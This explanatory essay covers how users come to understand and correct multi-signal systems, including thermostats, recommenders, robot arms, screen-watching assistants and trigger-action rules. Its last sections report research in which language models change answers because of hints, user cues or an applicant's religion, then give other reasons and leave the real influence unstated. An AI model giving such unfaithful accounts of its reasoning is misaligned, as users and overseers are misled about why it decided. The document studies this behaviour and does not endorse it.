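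Understanding a system better also doesn't guarantee that people will watch it more carefully. In the study *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested bad grammar, and those who understood the assistant better left more errors in their letters.

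## Can users correct a system that weighs several signals?

Users can usually override a system immediately, but they have less control over what it learns from the override, because a correction rarely shows which signal the user meant to correct. A thermostat treated one household's temporary change as a habit, and a robot arm can learn two things from a push meant to teach it one. Teaching people how a system works improves their understanding, but the evidence that it helps them correct the system is weak. Even people who write the rules themselves often misjudge when those rules will apply.

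### A thermostat that learns from every adjustment

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 households with a Nest thermostat. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks. Most participants were technically skilled, and many designed or wrote software for a living, so they were probably better able than most owners to work out what the device was doing.

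The Nest had two automatic functions. Auto-Schedule built a weekly heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes people made. It produced the first schedule in about a week and then kept adjusting it. The manufacturer did not publish the method. Auto-Away used a motion sensor in the wall unit. If the sensor detected no movement for about two hours, the Nest switched to a temperature the owner had chosen for an empty house.

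The Nest therefore combined only a few signals, and only loosely. But its owners had a problem that can arise with any system that learns from its users. Each time they changed the temperature, they were also teaching the thermostat what to do in the future, whether they meant to or not.

One man told Yang and Newman in February 2012 that his Nest thermostat worked well, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had visited, and the household had turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. The Nest learned the change as part of the household's routine. "I can't train it to make different assumptions", he said.

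The visit explained the change, but the Nest had no signal for a visit. It had the new temperature and the time somebody set it, so it could learn only that the household liked to be cooler at that time. The owner could change the temperature back, but the Nest would learn from that too.

Yang and Newman list other signals the Nest could have used, including who was at home, how active they were, the humidity and the sunshine. They do not think more sensors would solve the problem, because some preferences change and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They suggest letting people flag an exception, so that the system applies a change without learning from it. But they note that people may not know at the time that a change is exceptional, since a guest who comes for the weekend may stay for a month.

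Several owners found ways around the problem. One had adjusted the Nest constantly in the first week because it was fun, then found that the schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and afterwards made no more than three changes a day. Another set the schedule by hand because he did not want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought chose extreme temperatures and forgot to change them before going out. Others let the Nest learn and then deleted the settings they did not want.

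To use these workarounds, owners needed only a simple theory, that the Nest memorised whatever people did. The theory left out most of how the device worked, but owners could infer from it that they should give the Nest less to memorise. It did not help them when the learning failed in some other way. The man who had erased his schedule later deleted the temporary changes the Nest had picked up since, and it stopped learning altogether. He could not explain this and thought it was probably his own fault.

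Auto-Away gave people even less information. One owner often found that it had switched on while he was at home, so he pressed the thermostat to show that he was there. Later it did not switch on often enough, and he suspected that he had taught it not to by pressing too many times. Months afterwards he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. If the thermostat was combining movement with his presses, as he first thought, he should stop pressing. If the problem was only in detecting movement, he should move the thermostat instead.

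Another owner noticed his home getting warm while he worked and found that the Nest had let the temperature rise to about 80°F. He set it back to 73°F and turned Auto-Away off. For the next six hours he still walked past the sensor once an hour, because he wasn't sure it was really off. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty home. He regretted turning Auto-Away off but left it off, since he expected it to repeat its earlier mistake.

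Nine participants reported that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of these kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight reported that the learning did not work well. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed to switch on at least once while everyone was out. The manufacturer did not disclose its method, so Yang and Newman could not check participants' accounts of the Nest against how it actually worked. The study therefore cannot show whether owners with more accurate beliefs had more success with it.

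### Does a better mental model help?

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested this with AuPair, a music recommender they built. Users started a radio station by naming an artist, and AuPair played songs by similar artists. It judged similarity from the words people had used to describe each artist in sources such as music charts and Facebook pages.

Users could correct a station by rating a song, or by reporting that it was too mellow and asking for something more energetic. They could tell the station to prefer or avoid a description such as "garage rock", which changed the weight those words had when the system calculated similarity. They could also exclude whole categories, such as songs from the 1980s. Few systems give ordinary users such direct control over how much each feature counts.

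The 62 participants were between 18 and 35 years old, and only one knew any computer science. All of them received a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and 30 received another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked. Those 30 learned where the descriptions came from, which properties of the sound AuPair measured, and how it determined which words were important. AuPair weighted the words using a standard formula from text search, which gives more weight to words that few other descriptions contain. Someone who knows this can see why "Merseybeat", a name for the pop music of 1960s Liverpool, steers a station better than "oldies".

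Kulesza and colleagues measured understanding with six questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. A correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as −1. The researchers multiplied this by a confidence value from 1 to 4, which depended on how many of the options the person had been able to rule out. Totals could therefore run from −24 to +24. Suppose someone answers four questions correctly with a confidence of 3, and two wrongly with a confidence of 4:

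4 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 4

If the same person had been unsure about the two wrong answers, rating their confidence as 1, the total would have been 10. The score penalises confident mistakes, which are most likely to lead a user to a bad correction. It does not directly measure whether people knew how AuPair combined its features.

Participants then used AuPair at home and returned on the fifth day to answer the same questions. The people who had received the longer tutorial scored higher both times. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so using the recommender did not by itself improve people's understanding. It did make the group with the short tutorial more confident that they understood the system, raising their rating from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They were then about as confident as the other group, which ended at 5.3 and still understood the system much better.

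It is harder to tell whether understanding helped anyone correct the recommender, because only the listener can judge whether a station suits their taste. Kulesza and colleagues therefore asked people how satisfied they were and whether their adjustments had been worth the effort. The longer tutorial made no significant difference to satisfaction, and people's scores at the end of the study did not predict it either.

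Improvement did seem to matter. People whose scores rose most between the first day and the fifth were more likely to think their effort had been worthwhile, and they spent less time on the system. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that helping users understand a system's reasoning could help them correct it more efficiently.

The relationship was weak, however. Improvement accounted for about 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found their effort and about 6% of the variation in satisfaction. The satisfaction result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Some of the improvement may also have been chance, since a person who guessed unluckily on the first day would tend to do better by the fifth.

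Successful corrections may have improved people's understanding, rather than the other way round. A listener who asks for "Merseybeat" and immediately hears the right kind of song has learned something about the recommender. Kulesza and colleagues consider this unlikely, because people who made more adjustments improved more only if they had received the longer tutorial (a correlation of 0.39, against 0.01 in the other group). But the same pattern would appear if people can learn from their own corrections only once they know roughly how the system works. The tutorial would then still help by preparing people to learn by trial and error.

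Satisfaction also depended on the size of the music library, which users could not change by correcting the recommender, even if they understood every weight in it. AuPair's library had songs by about 5,300 artists, and one participant called the system excellent but complained that it needed more music.

Of the 30 people who received the longer tutorial, 22 became more confident in their ability to solve problems with unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the other 32. Kulesza and colleagues had worried that the details might overwhelm people, but there was no sign of that.

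### What a push teaches a robot

Researchers can specify exactly what each correction teaches a robot arm. Most robots that work close to people give way when pushed, then return to their original path, so a person who wants the arm to carry a cup lower has to keep pushing it down. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) developed a method that instead treats a push as evidence of what the person wants.

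The robot in this method scores every possible path with a weighted sum of features, such as how close the cup is to the table and how far it tilts, and follows the path with the highest score. It knows the features but not how much each one matters to the person. After a push, it takes four steps:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, moving the neighbouring parts of the path as well, and treats the bent path as the one the person wanted.
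2. It adds up each feature along the bent path and along its own path.
3. It changes the weights according to the differences.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

The rule for the third step is

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature total on the person's path − feature total on the robot's path)

Losey and colleagues derive this by assuming that people push the robot towards paths they consider better, and push no further than they need to. The robot then looks for weights that stay close to its starting weights and make the person's path score well compared with the robot's own path.

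Suppose that a robot is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table. It gives no weight to being close to the table, and it has a weight of −0.50 for tilt, so it tries to keep the cup level. Someone pushes the arm down. The feature for closeness to the table rises by 0.30, but the push also turns the wrist a little, and tilt rises by 0.10. With a learning rate of 1, the weights change as follows:

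| Feature | Change caused by the push | Weight before | After updating both weights | After updating only the larger change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | +0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tilt | +0.10 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

If the robot updates both weights, it learns to carry the cup lower but also gives less weight to keeping it level. Five such pushes would reduce the weight for tilt to zero, and the robot would no longer avoid tilting the cup, even if the coffee spilled. The person didn't want the tilt weight to change and can't see it changing, because at first the only visible effect is that the arm moves lower, as intended.

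Losey and colleagues therefore also tried a rule that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, on the assumption that the person meant to change a single feature. This makes sense only if the features are on comparable scales, which the researchers ensured. The robot selects the feature again at each moment, so a person can correct the height of the cup and then its tilt.

The guess can be wrong. If someone meant to straighten the cup but leaned on the arm while doing so, the height might change more than the tilt. The robot would then learn about height, which the person did not care about, and nothing about tilt. Updating both weights would at least have taught it something about tilt.

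In a simulation, Losey and colleagues compared the two rules, updating all the weights or one at a time, on a task with three features: the length of the path, the height above the table and the distance from the person. A simulated person who corrected the robot perfectly got the same results with either rule. Another simulated person tended to pull the arm towards their own body by accident while moving it down. This person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all the weights, and during 3.56 when it updated one at a time. When it updated all the weights, the robot first learned to stay near the person, who then had to undo that. The researchers built this error into the simulation, so the result shows that updating one weight at a time protects against it, but not how often real people make it.

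They also ran two studies with a real robot arm. In the first, ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, corrected a robot that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They spent less time and effort on a robot that learned from their pushes than on one that only gave way to them. The robot had only one weight to learn in each task, so this study could not distinguish between the two update rules. The second study compared the rules. According to an abstract reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), people did better when the robot learned one feature at a time, especially if a task required changes to several features.

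The participants did not need to know that the robot used a weighted sum, or which rule it used to update the weights. The designers had allowed for clumsy corrections. This may be more practical than teaching users to correct precisely, but it works only if the robot already has the right features.

*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) describes a person pushing a robot's arm aside so that it will not carry coffee over a laptop. If the robot has no feature for the distance to the laptop, it will attribute the push to some other feature that happened to change, and learn the wrong lesson. Something similar happened to the family with the pregnant daughter. Their Nest had no signal for a guest, so it attributed the change to the time of day.

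Keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that a robot that is unsure which of its explanations is correct may still fail to consider that all of them are wrong. One remedy is for the robot to check how well it can explain a push, and to update its weights only when it is confident in the explanation. This prevents it from learning something false, but it may still carry the coffee over the laptop next time. A user who does not know about the missing feature could easily conclude that the robot ignores all pushes.

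Methods of this kind also commonly assume that people can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary, according to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). The experiments on prediction give reason to doubt this, since people often misjudged what a system would do even when they could see all its weights. Somebody who wrongly expects the arm to hit a vase will push the arm, and the robot will learn from an unnecessary correction. Losey and colleagues reduce this risk by having the arm resist slightly, so that people can feel where it is heading.

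### Correcting an assistant with a thumb

A push has a direction, but many software assistants learn from much simpler reactions, such as whether the user accepts or dismisses a suggestion. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, an assistant that watches a computer screen and decides when to offer help. Coco uses recent screenshots, mouse and keyboard activity, notes on what the user did earlier, and general conclusions it has drawn about the user.

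Ten people used Coco for a week while doing their normal work. They could give a suggestion a thumbs up or a thumbs down, dismiss it unread, or ask for help when Coco had not offered any. Coco treated a dismissal as a sign that it should not have offered help, and a request as a sign that it should have offered help earlier. A language model then used these reactions to revise a list of written instructions about when to help.

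Coco's timing improved over the week. Shao and colleagues measured it with a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both unwanted suggestions and missed opportunities, and the average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten users received no helpful suggestions on the first day, but all six did later. However, the study had no comparison group, and the score counted a missed opportunity only if the user asked for help. So the score would also have risen if people had asked less often later in the week, perhaps because the novelty had worn off.

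The participants' screen data stayed on their own devices, so Shao and colleagues looked at what Coco had learned from one member of the research team. By the second day, its instructions listed a visible "TODO" in a document as a reason to offer help. By the fifth, they specified that help was welcome when the user was filling in a "TODO" but not when the user was scrolling through the document to check it. By the seventh, they also separated writing something new from adding material the user had already verified, which this person preferred to do alone.

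Coco had thus moved from a single signal to an interaction between the "TODO" and what the user was doing. A thumbs down does not show what was wrong, so the language model inferred this interaction by comparing cases where Coco had been wrong with nearby cases where it had been right. Such guesses can be wrong, since a person may dismiss a good suggestion because the phone is ringing. Shao and colleagues warn that an assistant like this may adapt too closely to passing behaviour, and recommend letting users inspect, edit and reset what it has learned.

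Coco's instructions are in ordinary language, so they should be easier to correct than the weights of a neural network. A user who reads that Coco will stay silent whenever she scrolls could delete that line, or add that she wants help when scrolling through a contract. The study did not test whether people can do this well, or report what they thought they were teaching Coco when they pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

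Another experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests that an accurate description of a user's preferences may not be enough. They had a language model play four users with different preferences, each defined by a written description, and judge when help would be welcome. They then gave the assistant the same description. With the language model from the user study, the average score was 0.19 without information about the user, 0.39 with the description, and 0.48 after learning from feedback instead. For one of the four users, however, the description gave a higher score (0.32) than feedback (0.21).

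The experiment shows that an assistant can receive a correct statement of someone's preferences and still apply it badly. The rule "only help me when I'm stuck" is clear, for example, but the assistant must judge from a few screenshots whether the person is stuck. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how well people can describe what they want.

### Rules with two conditions

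Users can avoid this guesswork by writing a device's rules themselves. Many people use services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") to turn on a light or send an e-mail when something happens. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, studied how people understand such rules, including rules with two conditions, which IFTTT did not allow at the time.

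They distinguish between events, which happen at one moment, such as a doorbell ringing, and states, which last, such as rain. When a rule has two conditions, an event and a state combine easily, because the system can check the state when the event happens. Two events are a problem, because they almost never happen at exactly the same moment. With two states, it may be unclear whether the system should act once, as soon as both are true, or at any time while they remain true.

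In an online study, Huang and Cakmak asked 60 people when rules of each kind would take effect.

| Conditions | Example | What people expected |
|---|---|---|
| An event and a state | The doorbell rings and it is raining | 85% of answers: when the event happens, if the state is already true |
| Two events | It turns 10:00 am and the doorbell rings | 55%: only if both happen at exactly the same time; about 7%: never |
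| Two states | It is raining and it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm | 38%: at any time while both are true; 30%: as soon as both are true |

Everyone could see which two signals the rule used and that it joined them with "and", but they still disagreed about what it would do. Knowing that both signals must be present is not enough to predict a system if one is momentary and the other lasts for hours.

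People also disagreed about when an action would end. If a rule turned the lights on at 10:00 am or when the doorbell rang, an average of 56% expected them to stay on. If it turned them on while it was raining or between 3:00 and 4:00 pm, 33% did. Most of the rest seem to have assumed that the lights would go off when the rain stopped or the hour was up, although the rule contained no instruction to turn them off.

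In a second study, 42 people wrote their own rules. One task was to have the system send an e-mail on days when the user got to work by 9:00 am. Half of the participants wrote a rule with two events, "I arrive at work" and "it turns 9:00 am". That rule would send the e-mail only if the user arrived at exactly 9:00. Only 12 people wrote a correct rule, such as one that checks at 9:00 am whether the user is at work.

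Another task was to keep the heating off unless the temperature outside fell below 40°F, in which case the thermostat should be set to 72°F. Thirty-three people wrote a rule that set the thermostat when it got cold, but only six of them added a rule to turn the heating off again. The other 27 had the right signal, threshold and action, but in a real home their heating would have come on the first cold night and stayed on.

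The confusion persisted after participants had written rules. They then considered a rule that turned on the lights if the user arrived home and it was between 6:00 and 11:00 pm. Asked what would happen if the user came home at 5:00 pm, 24 correctly answered that the lights would stay off. Ten thought the lights would come on at some point between 6:00 and 11:00 pm, and eight thought they would come on at 6:00 pm. These 18 people had in effect treated arriving home as being at home, which would still be true an hour later.

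The participants never saw their rules run, so they couldn't notice and fix mistakes. A lamp that stayed on all night would probably have alerted them. Researchers have studied how users fix rules much less than how they write them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) describe *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* as the first study of the whole process of finding and correcting such errors.

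Corrections can also cause new problems when several rules control the same device. Huang and Cakmak asked about a rule that unlocked the front door for ten seconds if the doorbell rang and the time was 3:00 pm. Twenty-eight of the 42 participants would have used it to let in visitors they expected at three. Suppose one of them does, and her first guest arrives at 3:05 and finds the door locked. She changes the condition to "between 2:30 and 3:30 pm", and the next guest gets in. Then she realises that the door will also open for a stranger while she is out, so she adds a second rule that locks it whenever nobody is home. If a friend rings at 3:00 pm before she gets home, one rule unlocks the door and the other locks it. The result depends on which rule the system applies last, and she can't work that out from the rules, even though she wrote both.

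## How can a user tell a combination of signals from reliance on one feature?

Unlike people who write a door's rules and can read them, most users have only the assistant's behaviour to go on. That behaviour often fits several hypotheses equally well, because signals tend to occur together. To tell a combination from a single feature, a user needs cases in which the signals conflict, and usually has to create them. Explanations can help, mainly when the user already suspects the right feature. The reasons language models give for their answers are somewhat informative, but they often leave out something that changed the answer.

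### Days when the signals agree

Suppose Nadia passes the display on a manager's door once a day for 20 working days. She thinks it uses talking, the calendar or both. On 11 days, the manager has a scheduled meeting and people are talking. On seven days, nothing is scheduled and nobody is talking. On one day, two people are chatting although the calendar is empty, and on another, the manager sits silently through a scheduled online course. The two signals therefore agree on 18 of the 20 days.

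| Days | Talking only | Calendar only | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 with talking and an event | busy | busy | busy | busy |
| 7 with neither | free | free | free | free |
| 1 with talking, no event | busy | free | free | busy |
| 1 with an event, no talking | free | busy | free | busy |

Nadia cannot tell from the first 18 days which of the four rules the display follows. If she believes the display uses the calendar and it actually uses only talking, she will still predict it correctly 90% of the time, and she may well blame the two misses on a faulty microphone.

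The last two days are diagnostic cases, in which rival explanations predict different things. She needs both. If the display shows busy during the unscheduled chat, she can drop two of the rules, but she can't tell "talking only" from "either is enough" until she sees what the display shows during the silent course.

She could easily miss them. If she passes the door on only five of the 20 days, chosen at random, the chance that she sees neither diagnostic day is

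(15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.55

and the chance that she sees both is about 5%. Even then, she has to know that the calendar was empty on the day of the chat. Watching for longer helps only slowly, because meetings produce both talking and calendar entries, so most new days look like the old ones.

### Changing one signal at a time

Nadia could ask the manager to help. They start in a silent office with an empty calendar, and the display shows free. They begin to talk, and the display changes to busy. If nothing else has changed, talking caused the change. By testing a calendar event without talking, and then both together, they can tell all four rules apart in a few minutes.

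This works less well when the display has a threshold. In the weighted sum from the first section, talking counts 0.5, constant typing 0.3 and a calendar event 0.2, and the display shows busy at 0.5 or more. Starting from a silent office with no typing and no event, Nadia tries each signal alone. Talking turns the display busy, but typing and the calendar event do nothing. She concludes that the display relies only on talking, but it uses all three signals, and typing and an event together would also have turned it busy.

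If she starts from a display that is already busy, she can make the opposite mistake and decide that talking doesn't matter, like the office worker who ruled out audio. To be certain, she would have to test every combination of signals, which means eight tests for three on-off signals and 1,024 for ten.

Software has the same difficulty. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), trained simple models to sort product reviews into positive and negative, using at most ten words for any one review. They compared methods for identifying which words the models had used. One method removed words one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the prediction changed. It did about as well as another method on a kind of weighted sum but much worse on decision trees, because changing a single feature often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

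A signal based on recent history can also mislead Nadia. Suppose the display uses the amount of talking over the past ten minutes. Nadia stops talking, sees that the display still says busy, and deletes the calendar event nine minutes later. A minute after that, the display changes to free, and she thinks deleting the event caused it. This confusion can occur even with one signal, since the Nest thermostat's single motion sensor had to detect nothing for about two hours before the heating changed. Nadia could wait for the display to settle after each change and then reverse the change. If the calendar mattered, putting the event back should turn the display busy again.

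### What behaviour alone can reveal

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer with unlimited data could predict an AI's behaviour. They assume the AI behaves as if it had a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and picks the decision that is best on average according to that model. They also assume the AI is "grounded", meaning its model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer knows the statistics of that environment perfectly but cannot look inside the AI.

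The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients do well on A, and half do well on B. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure.

The data don't show whether treatment A, which looks like the obvious choice, is better for patients on the new drug. The other 60% of patients had poor blood pressure, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment once a drug has improved it. Some hidden factor, such as fitness, may affect both their blood pressure and their recovery. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the data equally well. In one, 80% of patients on the new drug do well on A and 20% on B, so the AI would choose A. In the other, 40% do well on A and 80% on B, so it would choose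 B. The AI's behavior so far doesn't show which model it has.

Their main theorem gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. In this example, the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose B only if the worst possible result for A is better than the best possible result for B. In the worst case, none of the 60% would do well on A, and in the best case, all of them would do well on B:

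- worst case for A: 0.40 + 0 = 0.40
- best case for B: 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80

The condition fails by 0.40, so the AI might choose B, but it also fails by 0.80 in the other direction, so the AI could also choose A instead.

Now suppose that 80% of the patients had good blood pressure from the start, with the same success rates among them. The worst case for A would be 0.80 and the best case for B would be 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, so the observer could rule out B. Whether the observer can do this depends on how common the new situation already was in the data, and more data of the same kind would not help. If Nadia's manager began to hold every scheduled meeting by text chat, calendar events without talking would become routine, but Nadia has seen only one.

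An observer can narrow the range of possible behaviour by watching the AI in several environments, each with different variables held fixed. But an observer who knows that something will change, but not how, cannot rule out any decision, whatever the data.

These are worst-case results because they allow for any world model that fits the data, including contrived ones that training would be unlikely to produce. Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer who knows something about how the parts of the system are connected can rule out more. The theorem does not cover a door display, which has no goal to maximise. A visitor also has far less information than their ideal observer, since she sees only a handful of cases and often can't see the inputs.

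### Snow behind the wolf

An explanation can add information that behaviour doesn't. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested this by deliberately training a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

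Researchers showed 27 graduate students, who had all taken at least one machine learning course, ten decisions by a classifier that labeled animals as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct. The other two were errors that suggested the classifier relied on snow. It called a husky on snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.

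They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that makes many altered versions of an input, records how the classifier responds, and fits a simple model to the responses. LIME shows which patches of a photograph counted most towards the answer, and for the husky on snow these were patches of snow.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
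| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, all the students suggested patterns other than snow, including the 12 who also named snow. Afterwards, they were much more certain that snow decided the answer. A user needs the same increase in certainty to go from thinking that a system may use several features to thinking that it relies on a particular one.

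The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students may have thought harder because they were asked the same questions again. That probably doesn't account for a rise from 12 to 25. A more serious limit is that snow is easy to recognise as a bad reason once someone points it out, and nearly half the students had already thought of it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when users have no such suspicion. They trained image classifiers to rely on a signal with no real connection to the task (a spurious signal), such as a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to other pictures, and they counted the model as defective if this changed its answer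 to the expected one more than 85% of the time.

In the user study, 200 people judged classifiers that identified dog breeds. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw highlighted pixels, scores for how much named concepts mattered, the training pictures that had most influenced the answer, or no explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

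| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the defective model 3, while those who saw none rated it 4. Those who saw explanations may have sensed that something was wrong, but only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the model. Concept scores have a built-in advantage here, because somebody must name a concept before the method can score it.

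In separate tests on the models, Adebayo and colleagues found that highlighting methods often marked the tag even when the model did not rely on it. An explanation can therefore lead a user to think the model uses a signal that it does not. None of the methods reliably revealed when a model relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. LIME highlighted the snow for students in pictures that contained it, including the picture of a husky that broke the usual pattern. Adebayo and colleagues also considered an engineer who sees only pictures without the spurious signal, and found that the explanations then gave her little reason to suspect the model. Explanations seem most useful on the same diagnostic cases that a user would need to learn by observation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes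 Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion, proposing a different way to score explanations and arguing that some may reveal unknown spurious signals.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

A chat assistant can describe its reasons, and many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, in what is called a chain of thought. Researchers test whether this text is faithful by changing one signal. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

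Turpin and colleagues (2023) were among the first to do this. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. Young also describes the best-known follow-up, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen and colleagues (2025), which used six kinds of hint. When hints changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a user can't assume that a detailed explanation is faithful.

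In *Lie to Me*, Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer also has less room for one. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

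Measured faithfulness depends on the scoring method, so these figures don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 changed answers in three ways. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% as faithful, the same search backed by a panel of language models counted 82.6%, and a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted 69.7%.

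The methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to someone's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3% of those cases as faithful, while the stricter judge counted 53.9%. In most of the disputed cases, the model had mentioned the hint without presenting it as a reason for its answer. Someone who reads "The professor suggests B, but let me work through it" learns that the model saw the suggestion, and could reasonably infer that the suggestion didn't affect the answer.

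For an assistant that reads its user's e-mail, the source of a signal matters too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions accompanied by evidence of the user's preferences, such as political views. The evidence came from a profile, e-mails, Slack messages, notes or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, as if the assistant had looked it up.

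All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the evidence came through a tool, and when they had to infer the preference from raw material rather than read it in a summary. The share of all answers that followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came from a tool. Users are least likely to have signals from tools in mind, because they did not type them.

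Asking for sources did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to give the source of each piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer, the gap between the two channels narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored their answers to evidence in the user's own message without recording that they had done so.

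These measurements cover open-weight models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) offers a narrower test of recent closed models through a case study of six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models tried to identify a young author's writing, learned the correct answer, and then explained their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. But the model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it, so a good explanation of a mistake was not a sign of better judgement.

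### One hint, several reasons

When an assistant leaves out the signal that changed its answer, it usually gives other reasons instead. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer. It received two versions of an application with the same finances, one with an added sentence about the applicant's religion, and it rejected one and approved the other. It did not cite religion in either response. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debts relative to income as too serious to overlook, while in the approval it said that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed them.

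Each explanation is plausible by itself, and an applicant would see only one. She might conclude that the system weighs debt against credit history, pay off some of the debt and apply again. She would learn little by comparing two applications of her own, because the effect was small. Across 2,500 applications, the version that mentioned a minority religion had an approval rate 3.7 percentage points higher. The researchers needed a large sample to separate that difference from the many other reasons a decision might change.

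The same thing can happen with ordinary advice. Suppose Leila asks her assistant which laptop to buy. It has read an e-mail in which her brother praises one brand, and it recommends that brand, citing its battery, weight and price. Without the e-mail, it would have recommended another. Leila can check these reasons, and all three are true of the laptop. She now believes the assistant combines three features, and if she shops for a friend with the same needs, she will expect the same recommendation. The list may also satisfy her more than "your brother likes it" would have, since people in Lim and Oppenheimer's experiments were generally happier with more complex explanations.

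But the e-mail may not have decided the answer alone. In the weighted display, a calendar event has the smallest weight but can still change the result when the manager is typing constantly. The e-mail may likewise have tipped a close choice between two laptops that both suited Leila. A hint test shows that the hint made a difference in that case, but researchers would also have to change the stated reasons to find out whether they mattered.

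### Testing a stated reason

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this question on small open models. Each model chose among several candidates with short profiles, such as films, and said what was missing from one it had rejected. In one case, a model rejected *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length to the same profile did not change the model's choice.

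The results were mixed. With three models and four options, adding the missing fact to a candidate's profile switched the choice to that candidate more often than adding the unrelated sentence did. When only one of the two additions had this effect, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the unrelated sentence. The difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six options. About a third of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

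In Rastogi's clearest result, the same sentence, unrelated to the model's stated reason, changed the choice more often when he added it to the candidate the model had named than when he added it to one it had not mentioned. If he had tested only the missing fact, he might have attributed an effect to its content that any added sentence could have had. A user who edits a request and sees a new answer can make the same mistake by assuming that the content of the edit caused the change.

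The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process, and that asking it to explain may influence the decision.

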